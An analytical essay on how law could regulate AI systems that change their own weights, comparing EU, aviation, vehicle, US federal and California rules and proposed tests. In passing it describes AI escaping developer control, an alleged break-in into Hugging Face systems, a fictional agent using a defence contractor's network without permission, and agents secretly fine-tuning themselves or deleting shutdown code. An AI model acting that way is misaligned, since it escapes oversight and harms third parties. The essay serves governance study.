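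Ferrario and Hatherley raise another problem with changes that stay within the limits. A hospital's software might lawfully start giving a different answer for the same patient without the doctor knowing why. Even if the developer has documented the update, a doctor in an emergency has no time to read about it. Announcing every update would make the important ones easy to miss. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users when a change passes a threshold that matters for their work, with different thresholds for different users.

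They also reject stopping updates altogether, because a frozen system would gradually become less suited to its surroundings. This objection is weaker against a rule that bars models from changing their own weights, since people could still retrain them.

The timetable for the high-risk duties has been in dispute. The Act originally set them to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that already needed safety checks. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes how the European Commission then proposed making the start depend on its decision that standards and guidance were ready. Parliament accepted a delay but preferred fixed dates, in 2027 for the listed uses and 2028 for AI in those products. On Parliament's dates, the bank would not yet have to comply with Article 15 in December 2026.

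### The one-third guideline

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and these began to apply in August 2025. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. The company then has a provider's duties, but only for its own modification. If the company can't find out how much computation the original training used, it instead uses a third of the computation threshold that the guidelines set for that class of model.

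The guideline would exempt nearly all fine-tuning. For a given model, the computation used in training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If developers trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, another company could train it on almost 5 trillion more before becoming the provider. At 500 tokens each, the roughly 200 examples that noticeably weakened refusals in the runs by Cao and colleagues would contain 100,000 tokens, one fifty-millionth of the threshold.

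The Commission set the one-third threshold to decide who should do the paperwork, not when a model had become dangerous, so this isn't a flaw in the guideline. It would be a flaw in a static-weight rule that used the same threshold to exempt small updates. Such a rule would also have to specify whether to count updates together. Fifty updates that each used 1% of the original computation would together exceed the threshold, although each would be far below it.

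The guideline also concerns companies that modify somebody else's model. A developer that keeps training its own model remains its provider. The guideline's threshold would therefore not apply to a model that retrained itself on its developer's computers, however much computation it used.

### "Self-evolving behaviour" in machinery

A new EU regulation on machinery applies from 20 January 2027. (The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), gives 14 January, which the EU later corrected.) The regulation requires an independent assessment for six categories of product, two of which involve machine learning. One is safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The other is machines with such systems built in, if the systems have not been on sale separately. Both categories cover only products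 whose learned behaviour performs a safety function.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", which matters for some ordinary products. One example is a robot arm with a camera and a neural network that stops the arm when a person comes too close. The manufacturer trains the network on pictures and fixes its weights before installing it. If the network's behaviour counts as self-evolving, the manufacturer needs an outside assessor. Otherwise, the machine learning alone doesn't put it in either category.

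Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, concludes that the regulation covers such frozen models. It argues that the main danger comes from how a model acquired its behaviour. The robot's network reacts to scenes that no programmer described, so its behaviour is hard to predict even if it has stopped learning. Intertek accepts that continuous learning creates extra problems, including forgetting and a need for repeated validation, but it doesn't think the regulation's coverage depends on them.

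The wording, however, suggests a narrower reading that excludes frozen networks. A frozen network no longer evolves, and its engineers, not the network, decided when it should change. If every trained model were self-evolving, the phrase would add almost nothing to "using machine learning approaches". The law's history also favours the narrower reading. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered AI systems that perform safety functions in general, and the final law replaced this with the phrase about self-evolution.

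The narrower reading seems to fit the regulation's wording better, though Intertek may better explain why somebody would want these products checked. Intertek sells help with complying with the regulation, so it would gain if more products needed assessment. It refers to "expert interpretations" without naming the experts.

The European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) records that official guidance was still in preparation in April 2025, with a plan to finish the guide by the day the regulation applies. The guide could offer examples and good practice, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the regulation. The bodies that carry out independent assessments had set up their own working group on AI safety features.

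For now the dispute may affect few manufacturers. A representative of the European standards organisations told the same meeting that AI-based safety systems did not appear to be in use in many machines. The Commission can also add categories to the list or remove them on the basis of accident data.

If Intertek is right, a manufacturer needs an outside assessor whether or not it freezes its model, so it gains nothing under these categories by freezing it. On the narrower reading, a manufacturer that freezes its model doesn't need an outside assessor, so the law would encourage static weights without requiring them.

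Another part of the regulation comes closer to requiring them. Its rules for control systems do not allow a machine to change its own settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. The robot arm could learn a faster way to stack boxes but not a shorter safe distance from people. Someone has to judge whether each change is hazardous, which a plain static-weight rule makes unnecessary. The manufacturer must also keep a record of new versions of safety software for five years after installing them.

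### Frozen models in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to a static-weight rule. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from March 2024, applies only to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval. The paper defines online learning as the continuous updating of a model's parameters during operation as new data arrives. In offline learning, the model stops changing at the end of development.

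The paper doesn't ban online learning, but it offers no method for showing that a system that learns online is safe. An applicant would have to invent one and persuade the agency to accept it, which could be almost as effective as a ban.

EASA planned to restrict even models with frozen weights. Aviation engineers give each piece of software an assurance level based on the harm its failure could cause, from A for catastrophic failures to D for minor ones. EASA said it would at first keep machine learning out of software at levels A and B, and would accept models trained without labelled examples only at level D. Freezing the weights removes one source of uncertainty but doesn't show how a network will behave in conditions missing from its training data.

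The evidence must cover how people produced the model as well as how it performs. An applicant has to show where the data came from, that it represents the conditions in which the system will operate, and that the test data is sufficiently independent of the training data. The agency also distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, the version engineers adapt to the onboard hardware. Adapting a model can change its weights, so an approval that covered only the trained model might not cover the weights in use.

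In November 2025 the agency published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers would train models offline and introduce new versions through a controlled, documented process. Operators would monitor the system in service for declining performance.

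Suppose a camera system that helps pilots find the runway performs badly when the sun is low. Under the proposal, it could not adjust its weights during flight. The operator would record the failures, the developer would retrain the model on the ground, and the new version would go through the change process before any aircraft used it. Pilots might have to avoid the system at sunset for months. The delay is tolerable because pilots can land without the system, but they may not be able to land without a more automated one.

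Air traffic control works similarly. A provider that changes its equipment or software must manage that change together with any changes to procedures and staff, and the responsible authority approves them as a whole.

The aviation proposal is not yet law, and EASA (2026) still called it a proposal in a paper for a September 2026 conference. A second proposal is meant to connect it to existing aviation rules. EASA is also expanding its guidance. A new version of the concept paper, open for comment until August 2026, adds reinforcement learning and more heavily automated systems. This does not necessarily mean accepting models that learn in flight, because developers can train a model with reinforcement learning in a simulator and then freeze it.

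### Software updates in cars

UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and Japan apply to road vehicles, controls software updates but has no comparable limit on learning. A manufacturer must track which software versions affect a vehicle's approved features, protect updates against tampering, and go back to the approval authority if an update would affect those features.

The regulation defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change of configuration parameters. New weights that a manufacturer sends to its cars clearly fit this definition. A car that retrained its own driving model overnight would be a harder case, because its parameters would have changed without any package arriving. The manufacturer might argue that no update had occurred, and the authority could reply that the software no longer matched the version on record. The authority's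 argument seems stronger, but the drafters evidently had in mind changes that come from outside the car.

### How the rules compare

| | What stays fixed | Who approves a change | Main evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | The device's purpose and anything outside the plan | FDA staff approve the plan; the manufacturer applies it | Tests set out in the plan | In use and optional |
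| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The intended purpose and the limits set in advance | Usually the provider itself | Technical documentation and monitoring after sale | In force, with high-risk dates in dispute |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety limits that learning could make hazardous | The manufacturer, with an outside assessor for listed products | Risk assessment and a record of software versions | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
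| EU aviation proposal | The whole model during operation | The aviation authority, through the change process | Data records, tests and monitoring in service | Proposal |
| UN vehicle software rules | The approved version | The manufacturer, or the authority if approved features are affected | Version records and protection against tampering | In force |

Only the aviation proposal would ban learning in operation. The FDA and the EU's lawmakers limit what learning may change, which suits products that need frequent retraining. But these limits complicate approval, because somebody has to foresee the useful changes and choose tests that will detect the harmful ones.

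A change plan is much easier to write for a product with one job. Before retraining an intensive-care alarm, a company can set the minimum share of emergencies the alarm must catch. A chatbot writes software, discusses illnesses and helps with tax forms. No short list of tests would cover all of its uses, and in the experiments on emergent misalignment, damage appeared in subjects far from the training data. A change plan for such a model would need very broad tests or strict limits on what the model could learn.

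All of these rules also apply only to products that somebody intends to sell or use for a regulated purpose. The Machinery Regulation covers a robot arm, and the AI Act's high-risk rules cover a bank's lending model even if the bank built it for itself. AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If a company let a model retrain itself repeatedly but used it only to develop the next model, none of these approval requirements would apply.

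## Proposed bans on self-improving AI and what their words cover

Members of Congress and California legislators have proposed several bills on AI that improves itself, but none simply forbids a deployed model to change its own weights. Most deal with what an AI system could do or how companies use AI in research. None is law, and the federal bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

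### A definition without a ban

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics. An AI system must have all three, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives.
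- It can match or exceed people at most mental tasks.
- It may be able to "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

The word "functions" covers more than weights. A coding agent that rewrites its own tools, as in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* experiments, enhances its functions without changing its weights. But the third characteristic excludes self-modification that doesn't threaten human control, including weight changes that a static-weight rule would forbid. It also concerns what a system can do, so a model could meet it without ever having changed itself.

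The bill doesn't ban anything that meets this definition. It uses the term "superintelligence" mainly in instructions to the Department of Energy, which would set up a testing programme within 90 days. The department would help Congress judge whether AI systems might become superintelligent, and would propose ways to prevent or manage this, possibly including nationalisation.

Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data or weights on request. These duties apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 1 trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

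6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶

The 27B model that rewrote its own weights in Fan and colleagues' work would have to be trained on more than 600 trillion tokens to reach the bill's threshold. The bill would therefore not cover one of the clearest demonstrations of a model editing its own weights.

A developer that refused to take part in testing would be fined at least $1 million a day. The same fine would apply to anyone who deployed a covered system without meeting these duties. "Deploy" means giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so the ban on deployment doesn't cover internal use. The testing duty also applies to systems used only internally, because it covers anyone who designs or owns a covered system, even before release.

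The programme would gather data on how likely a system is to cause incidents, including those in which it "alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization". A model that rewrote its weights to remove a safety constraint would fit that description. But the bill sets no penalty for such an incident, only for avoiding the tests or deploying a system without taking part in them.

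The department would also have 360 days to recommend permanent rules to Congress, drawing on what the tests found about self-replication and automated AI development. The rules could include licences. S. 2938 doesn't contain a static-weight rule, but it could lead to one later.

### Khanna's ban on changing objectives and controls

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a stricter plan, the Human Control Over AI Act, in September 2026. The bill would ban recursive self-improvement, and it would also forbid a model to alter its shutdown controls, its containment or its own core objectives. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from a CNBC report on a summary of the bill, so the exact wording may differ.

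Of the federal proposals, Khanna's bill is the closest to a static-weight rule, because it restricts what a model does to itself and makes an exception for approved changes. But the two rules would often cover different acts. Shutdown controls are usually in the software around a model, so an agent could delete the line of code that makes it stop on command without changing its weights. Khanna's bill would cover this, but a static-weight rule would not. A model that retrained itself overnight on new tax laws would break a static-weight rule, but it might not break Khanna's if its objectives stayed the same and one round of training didn't count as "recursive".

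An inspector would find the term "core objectives" hard to apply. A language model has no file listing its objectives, so people have to infer them from its behaviour. Training on a narrow task can also cause a model to misbehave in unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment, so a description of an update may not show whether it affects those objectives.

It is unclear from the summary whether the agency would approve an activity or each of its results. If it approved the activity, it could authorise a continuing process such as Cursor's training cycle in advance, much as the FDA does with change plans.

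The agency would license both the training and the deployment of models, which suggests that the rules would cover internal work. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency. Employees would face criminal penalties if they disabled safeguards, shutdown switches, logging or containment, or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. Stan mentions no penalty for cases where a model changes itself without any employee intending it. That gap could matter because such a ban is meant partly to prevent unplanned changes.

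Khanna cites a "civilizational extinction risk" as the reason for the bill. He says he based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, not on requests from AI executives.

### The Sanders and Casar ban on dangerous traits

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

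*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system need meet only one. The first covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Unlike Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, neither requires the capacity for self-modification. A model that equalled people at most tasks could therefore be illegal even if it had no way to change itself.

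The bill also bans some systems that aren't yet superintelligent. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill as defining a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy (even internally) a system that has any of them.

The first of the six is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Neither Reason nor the sponsors' summary says whether self-modification is among the other four.

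Its absence might make little difference for the most capable models, because a model that could retrain itself well could probably train other models too, and so would have the first trait. It would matter more for small systems such as SEAL's 1-billion-parameter model, which few people would describe as able to automate AI research. A static-weight rule would still require approval for that model's updates.

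Companies couldn't comply with the ban by freezing a model's weights, so the bill covers the training of successor models, which a rule that only requires static weights does not. The drawback is that the bill also prohibits a model whose research skills nobody has used.

People who violate the bill could receive up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forcing a company to dissolve. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the new agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

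In a press release from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that a few technology billionaires shouldn't decide humanity's future. Casar says advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck. Neither argument depends on how a system becomes dangerous, which may explain why their proposed ban covers abilities rather than particular ways of acquiring them.

### Monitoring automated research

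The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, would have the government gather information first. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models under agreements with their developers, would track how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. CAISI's tests before a model's release would have to measure this ability directly.

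CAISI could also request a company's internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work the company completes without human review. Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes to a company's training code in a week and people review 600 of them, leaving 40% unreviewed. If that share rose to 80% over six months, officials would have a warning that people were losing track of the process, even if every model's weights had stayed fixed.

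Such figures would be easy to misread. An engineer who approves 600 changes in an afternoon has technically reviewed them all, so a company could report a reassuring number with little real oversight. The bill would also let officials ask how companies made their estimates, which should help a little.

The press release describes no ban or penalty. Whitesides says the bill would inform the government "when frontier labs partner with federal evaluators", so a company without such a partnership might not have to answer. The sponsors argue that the most advanced models are often ones the public never sees, and that the government can't tell how quickly their research abilities are growing. They present the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated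 AI development. Monitoring alone wouldn't slow automated research, but the government would need this kind of information to limit it later.

### California's limits on computing power

California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. It would allow the state to slow such research. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), AI developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the reports.

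The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, could limit the computing power used for frontier research and require that a minimum share of computing power go to reducing risks. It could also delay or limit a company's internal use of models that automate AI research.

Suppose a company uses 60% of its 100,000 chips for research and the state lowers the limit to 40%. Research computation falls by a third. In Tadepalli's model, progress on methods is proportional to research computation raised to the power 0.45, so if nothing else changes, the rate becomes

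(2/3)^0.45 ≈ 0.83

of what it was, a slowdown of about 17%. If the company then expands to 150,000 chips, 40% gives it 60,000 again, the same number it used for research before the limit. A cap on the share of computing power would therefore need frequent tightening to have a lasting effect on a growing company.

The authority to delay internal use may matter more, because it would let the state keep a company from using a new model to develop the next one, whether or not the new model had changed its own weights.

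Reports differ on whether the limits would apply automatically or only after officials found a problem. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a cap on computing power and a waiting period before internal use, both of which the state would adjust every quarter. Becker told the outlet that the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes powers that the state could use only after certain findings, such as that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. None of these reports mentions a penalty for breaking the limits.

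Senator Becker's main argument is that AI capabilities could grow explosively and that the state must be able "to throttle it back", according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports the bill, argues that competition keeps companies from adopting basic safety practices, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. If Adler is right, a limit on all the leading labs could help companies that want to slow down but fear falling behind.

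California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who is also sponsoring the bill, sued OpenAI in November. He alleges that experimental models escaped the company's control and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reported allegations concern poor security and monitoring, and a rule requiring static weights would not obviously have prevented the break-in.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, is one of two other related California proposals. It would make developers assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before they use a model internally or release it. State-assigned evaluators would oversee large developers, and the emergency office could suspend a model's training, use or release. This oversight resembles the approval that a static-weight rule requires, but it covers new models regardless of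 who or what produced their weights.

State senator Jerry McNerney has proposed temporarily pausing the development of recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that combines a moratorium on self-improving AI with stronger human oversight and emergency shutdown plans. Of the California proposals, the pause sounds closest to a static-weight rule, but its reach depends on how "self-improving" is defined. If the term covered only models that change themselves, companies could still use AI to build successors, but if it included successor training, the pause could stop much of the work at the leading labs.

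| Proposal | What it restricts | Who could break it | Internal use | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Avoiding federal tests; deploying without taking part | Developers and anyone who deploys a covered system | Testing applies; the ban on deployment doesn't | At least $1 million a day |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Recursive self-improvement; changes to a model's own objectives or controls | Includes employees who disable safeguards or deploy unauthorised systems | Probably covered, since training needs a licence | Criminal penalties for those employees |
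| S. 5493 (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligence and systems with any precursor trait | Anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys one | Covered | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (Whitesides and Harrigan) | Nothing; it adds monitoring | Nobody | Monitored | None described |
| SB 27 (Becker) | Computing power for research and internal use of research models | The largest developers | Covered | None reported |
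| AB 1 (Bauer-Kahan) | Use or release without a risk assessment | Frontier developers | Covered | The state could suspend training, use or release |

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. Unlike the stricter American proposals, they exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. They also don't prohibit models from updating themselves. A Chinese company that let an unreleased model retrain itself would therefore not break these measures, though other rules might still apply.

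### Would the bans outlaw today's models?

Several of these proposals depend on what counts as self-improvement, and a broad definition could include AI that companies already use. Del Schlangen makes this objection to S. 5493 in Reason, citing the sponsors' own description of current models. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that these models can "automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities as banned traits, so if their description is accurate, it would make leading companies' current models illegal.

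People could argue about whether a model "greatly" accelerates research. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic would be relevant but not conclusive evidence. But Schlangen points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. A model that could carry out a modest research project alone might meet the definition even if it hardly affected the overall pace of research.

The ban on possession makes the problem larger. Anyone can download the weights of some very capable models, including Kimi K3. If one of them had a banned trait, a university or small company with a copy might be breaking the law without having trained anything. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so an engineer who had read about a model's research abilities couldn't defend themselves just by saying they hadn't meant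 to break the law.

Neither sponsor appears to have answered Schlangen directly, but their statements suggest they want to cover at least some existing systems. Casar says companies have already built models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and wants an immediate ban on such systems. The new agency's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities suggests that a company might be able to keep a model after removing a banned trait.

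This reply is reasonable given the bill's purpose, but it doesn't fix the bill's unclear wording. Removing a model's ability to do AI research while keeping its ability to program would be difficult because the two overlap heavily. A company that tried would need to know how much research ability the bill allows, and the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence sets no clear limit. The bill would be fairer if it gave owners a fixed period to have their models tested before criminal penalties applied.

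Casar has since called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which might attract Republican votes. But when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493. According to Reason, that bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so a skinny bill would have to supply a definition.

Khanna's proposal could have the same problem. The ban would stop a common practice if a model counts as recursively self-improving whenever engineers use it to write code for its successor, but it might not apply to any company yet if the definition requires that people play no part in the cycle. SB 27 is less open to this objection because officials could restrict today's research without declaring the models themselves illegal.

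A rule that simply required a model's weights to stay fixed would avoid most of the problem, because it would ban very little of what the major developers now sell. For the same reason, it would do little to address the concerns of the bills' sponsors.

### Limits on what Congress and California can do

S. 5493 may be the most exposed to a constitutional challenge, because US criminal laws must give people fair notice of what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law as too vague. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence might face a similar challenge, although the list of six traits would help the government. Free speech is a weaker objection to a rule about weight updates. Courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) a federal appeals court upheld limits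 on code because they targeted what it did rather than what it expressed. On that basis, a ban on running an update in a data centre would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing the method. California's monthly reports could be challenged as compelled speech, though figures on computing power are less contentious than opinions. The state also may not discriminate against interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court left states considerable freedom to regulate in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's standards for pork produced elsewhere.

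Congress could also override California's bills. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would block, for three years after it passed, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek reports that the draft could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements on testing and controlling AI development. As of early December, nobody had formally introduced it.

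## Where a legal line could be drawn

A law can draw an enforceable line between learning at inference time and self-modification if the line depends on which values change and how long the changes last. The line can't depend on whether a model "learns", because models learn from ordinary prompts. A few designs, such as fast weights that software saves between sessions, would still need separate rules.

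Lawyers disagree about whether even ordinary conversation counts as a change to an AI. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions "adaptiveness", and the European Law Institute has discussed whether this could include a chatbot that adjusts its answers during a conversation. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) reject that reading for models in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's science service. They argue that a conversation or a remembered fact changes a model's input rather than the model itself, though it may change the wider system.

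*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the Act's term "substantial modification". Learning within a session doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. Weight updates after deployment may count unless the original assessment covered them. The hardest case is an agent whose stored memories gradually change its behaviour while its weights stay the same.

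### Six possible tests

Under a storage test, a change counts as self-modification if it alters the model's weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues draw a similar distinction, counting fine-tuning, deleting knowledge and storing the weights at lower precision as changes to the model, but not better prompts, tools or sampling methods. The test could therefore cover a server that automatically compresses a model to save memory, though hardly anyone would call that learning.

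Under a persistence test, the legal line depends on whether a change outlasts the session. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of changing a trained model, partly by how long the change lasts. Developers who use temporary weight updates may have to prove that the software restores the original values. A production system prompt persists without changing the weights, and some weight updates accumulate with no planned end.

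A reach test would separate changes that affect one user from changes that affect everybody. It would focus attention on the updates that can do the most damage at once. But a change that affects only one user can still be dangerous if that user is a hospital or is planning a cyberattack.

The law could instead cover only changes made by an optimiser, a procedure such as gradient descent that searches for values with a better score. This would miss the 27B model that wrote its new weights directly, and methods that edit a fact in the weights with a formula. It would cover the delta rule, which takes a gradient step at every token, and arguably GEPA, which searches for better prompts.

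An approval test depends on who started a change and who approved the result. An engineer might start a training run and a script might automatically release the new model, or an agent might start the run and an engineer might check the model before it goes into use. The agent's run seems safer because of that check.

Finally, a capability test would measure how much a change alters what the model can do. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose scoring the old and new versions on four broad abilities and adding up the differences, ignoring their signs. If the scores go from (4, 3, 5, 2) to (4, 4, 3, 2), the total is

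|4 − 4| + |4 − 3| + |3 − 5| + |2 − 2| = 3

They prefer this total to the largest single difference, which is 2 here, because it keeps track of successive updates. If a second update raises the first score by one point, the total rises to 4 but the largest difference stays at 2. A developer couldn't hide a large change by splitting it into small ones, provided the regulator always compared the latest version with the original.

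The study leaves the threshold to policymakers because it finds no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. Ability scores can also miss important changes. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of a hospital triage system that its provider retrains every night during an outbreak. Its accuracy stays stable, but its explanations become useless to doctors. Ability scores could also miss weaker refusals, and Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities don't.

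Measuring computation is a poor substitute for testing. Afdideh and colleagues cite the objection that the EU's one-third guideline may miss knowledge editing and activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs. Both can change behaviour substantially with hardly any computation.

### Eight cases

| Case | Alters weights? | Outlasts the session? | Reaches other users? | Uses an optimiser? | Who starts and approves it? | Change in capability |
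|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long conversation | No | No | No | No | The user starts it; nobody approves | Temporary |
| Memory kept across sessions | No | Yes | Only if shared | Usually no | The user or model; usually nobody approves each note | Can be large |
| Fast weights reset after use | Unclear | No | No | Often | The model; people approved the design | Temporary |
| The same state saved and reloaded | Unclear | Yes | Only if shared | Often | Software; nobody approves each state | Could build up |
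| An adapter generated for one user | Adds weights | Only if saved | No | No, once the generator is trained | The user; people approved the generator | Usually narrow |
| Scheduled retraining with no approval of each run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | People set the schedule; nobody approves the result | Varies by run |
| An agent that fine-tunes a copy of its own model | In the copy | Yes | Only if the copy goes into use | Yes | The agent; perhaps nobody approves | Hard to predict |
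| An agent that rewrites its scaffold | No | Yes | Only if shared | It may search and test | The agent; perhaps nobody approves | Can be large |

The tests give the most consistent results for a long conversation, which nobody has much reason to restrict. Their differences are most useful for fast weights. The numbers and the arithmetic may be identical whether the software resets the fast weights or saves them, so the storage and optimiser tests can't separate the two cases, but the persistence test can. Whether they are reset matters because fast weights that disappear can't carry one user's bad data into the next session or gradually make an old safety test out of date.

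A rule based on persistence alone would cover too much, because an agent that writes a note after every task would need a signature for every note. Adding the storage test, which limits the rule to changes in weights, removes this problem. But it also exempts an agent that rewrites its scaffold, even though the *Darwin Gödel Machine* more than doubled its score on SWE-bench that way. Under the capability test, that agent would be one of a regulator's highest priorities, well above an adapter trained on one customer's product manual.

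Scheduled retraining and an agent's secret fine-tuning run look much alike under the first four tests. If they produced the same weights, those weights would be equally safe or unsafe. But engineers know when the scheduled run will happen and can prepare to test the result.

The most workable rule would cover new weights that remain after a session ends, including adapters and fast weights, but not notes or prompts. It would also need to define a session, because an agent can work on one project for weeks and a developer could avoid the rule by never ending the session.

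### Whose weights are "its own"?

A ban on a model changing "its own" weights works only if people can tell which model acted and which one changed. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates how hard this could be with a fictional case set in 2030. A user lets Claude improve a home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which consult models from other companies, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The 18 Claudes might be one agent, because they started as identical copies, or 18 agents, because each has its own task and memory.

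Suppose one of those Claudes fine-tunes the weights that another one uses. The ban applies if they are all one model, because that model has changed itself, but not if they are 18 models. Arbel and colleagues find a similar gap in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The law covers the risk that a model will evade its developer's control, but doesn't specify how to attribute the evasion when millions of running instances share weights.

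Ferrario distinguishes whether an updated system is still the same system from whether two systems running at once are the same. The EU AI Act handles updates through its rules on substantial modification, but it has no separate test for simultaneous copies. Ferrario would compare what the systems are for, what standards they must meet and how well they meet them. Under that approach, a copy that fine-tuning had made noticeably better would count as a different system, so a ban on changing "its own" weights would not cover successful self-improvement. Comparing weights files doesn't help either, because the copy's file changes at the first training step.

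A simpler rule would drop "its own" and require approval before anyone uses new weights, whether a person or a model produced them. This would also cover successor models, and it would add little work for companies whose staff already approve each release.

If the penalty for breaking a static-weight rule fell on a company, the law wouldn't have to count AIs. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links an AI's action to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which divides AIs into separate agents with stable goals. They want both because they expect that the law will sometimes have to penalise AI agents directly. A static-weight rule that penalises companies needs only thin identity.

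### Who is responsible for an "autonomous" change?

"Autonomously" is hard to define because a person sets up almost every automatic process. Cursor's engineers chose Composer's rewards and training cycle, so the company could argue that Composer doesn't update itself autonomously even if nobody looks at a new version. But if "autonomously" meant only that software carried out the steps, it would cover all modern training, since nobody adjusts billions of weights by hand. A drafter can avoid the problem by stating what a person must do, such as approve the exact weights before use.

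The duty also has to fall on somebody a court can fine. Under the California law reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It concerns lawsuits over harm, so it wouldn't reach an unapproved update that hurt nobody, and defendants can still present evidence that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. A static-weight rule could similarly bar defendants from arguing that the AI updated its weights autonomously.

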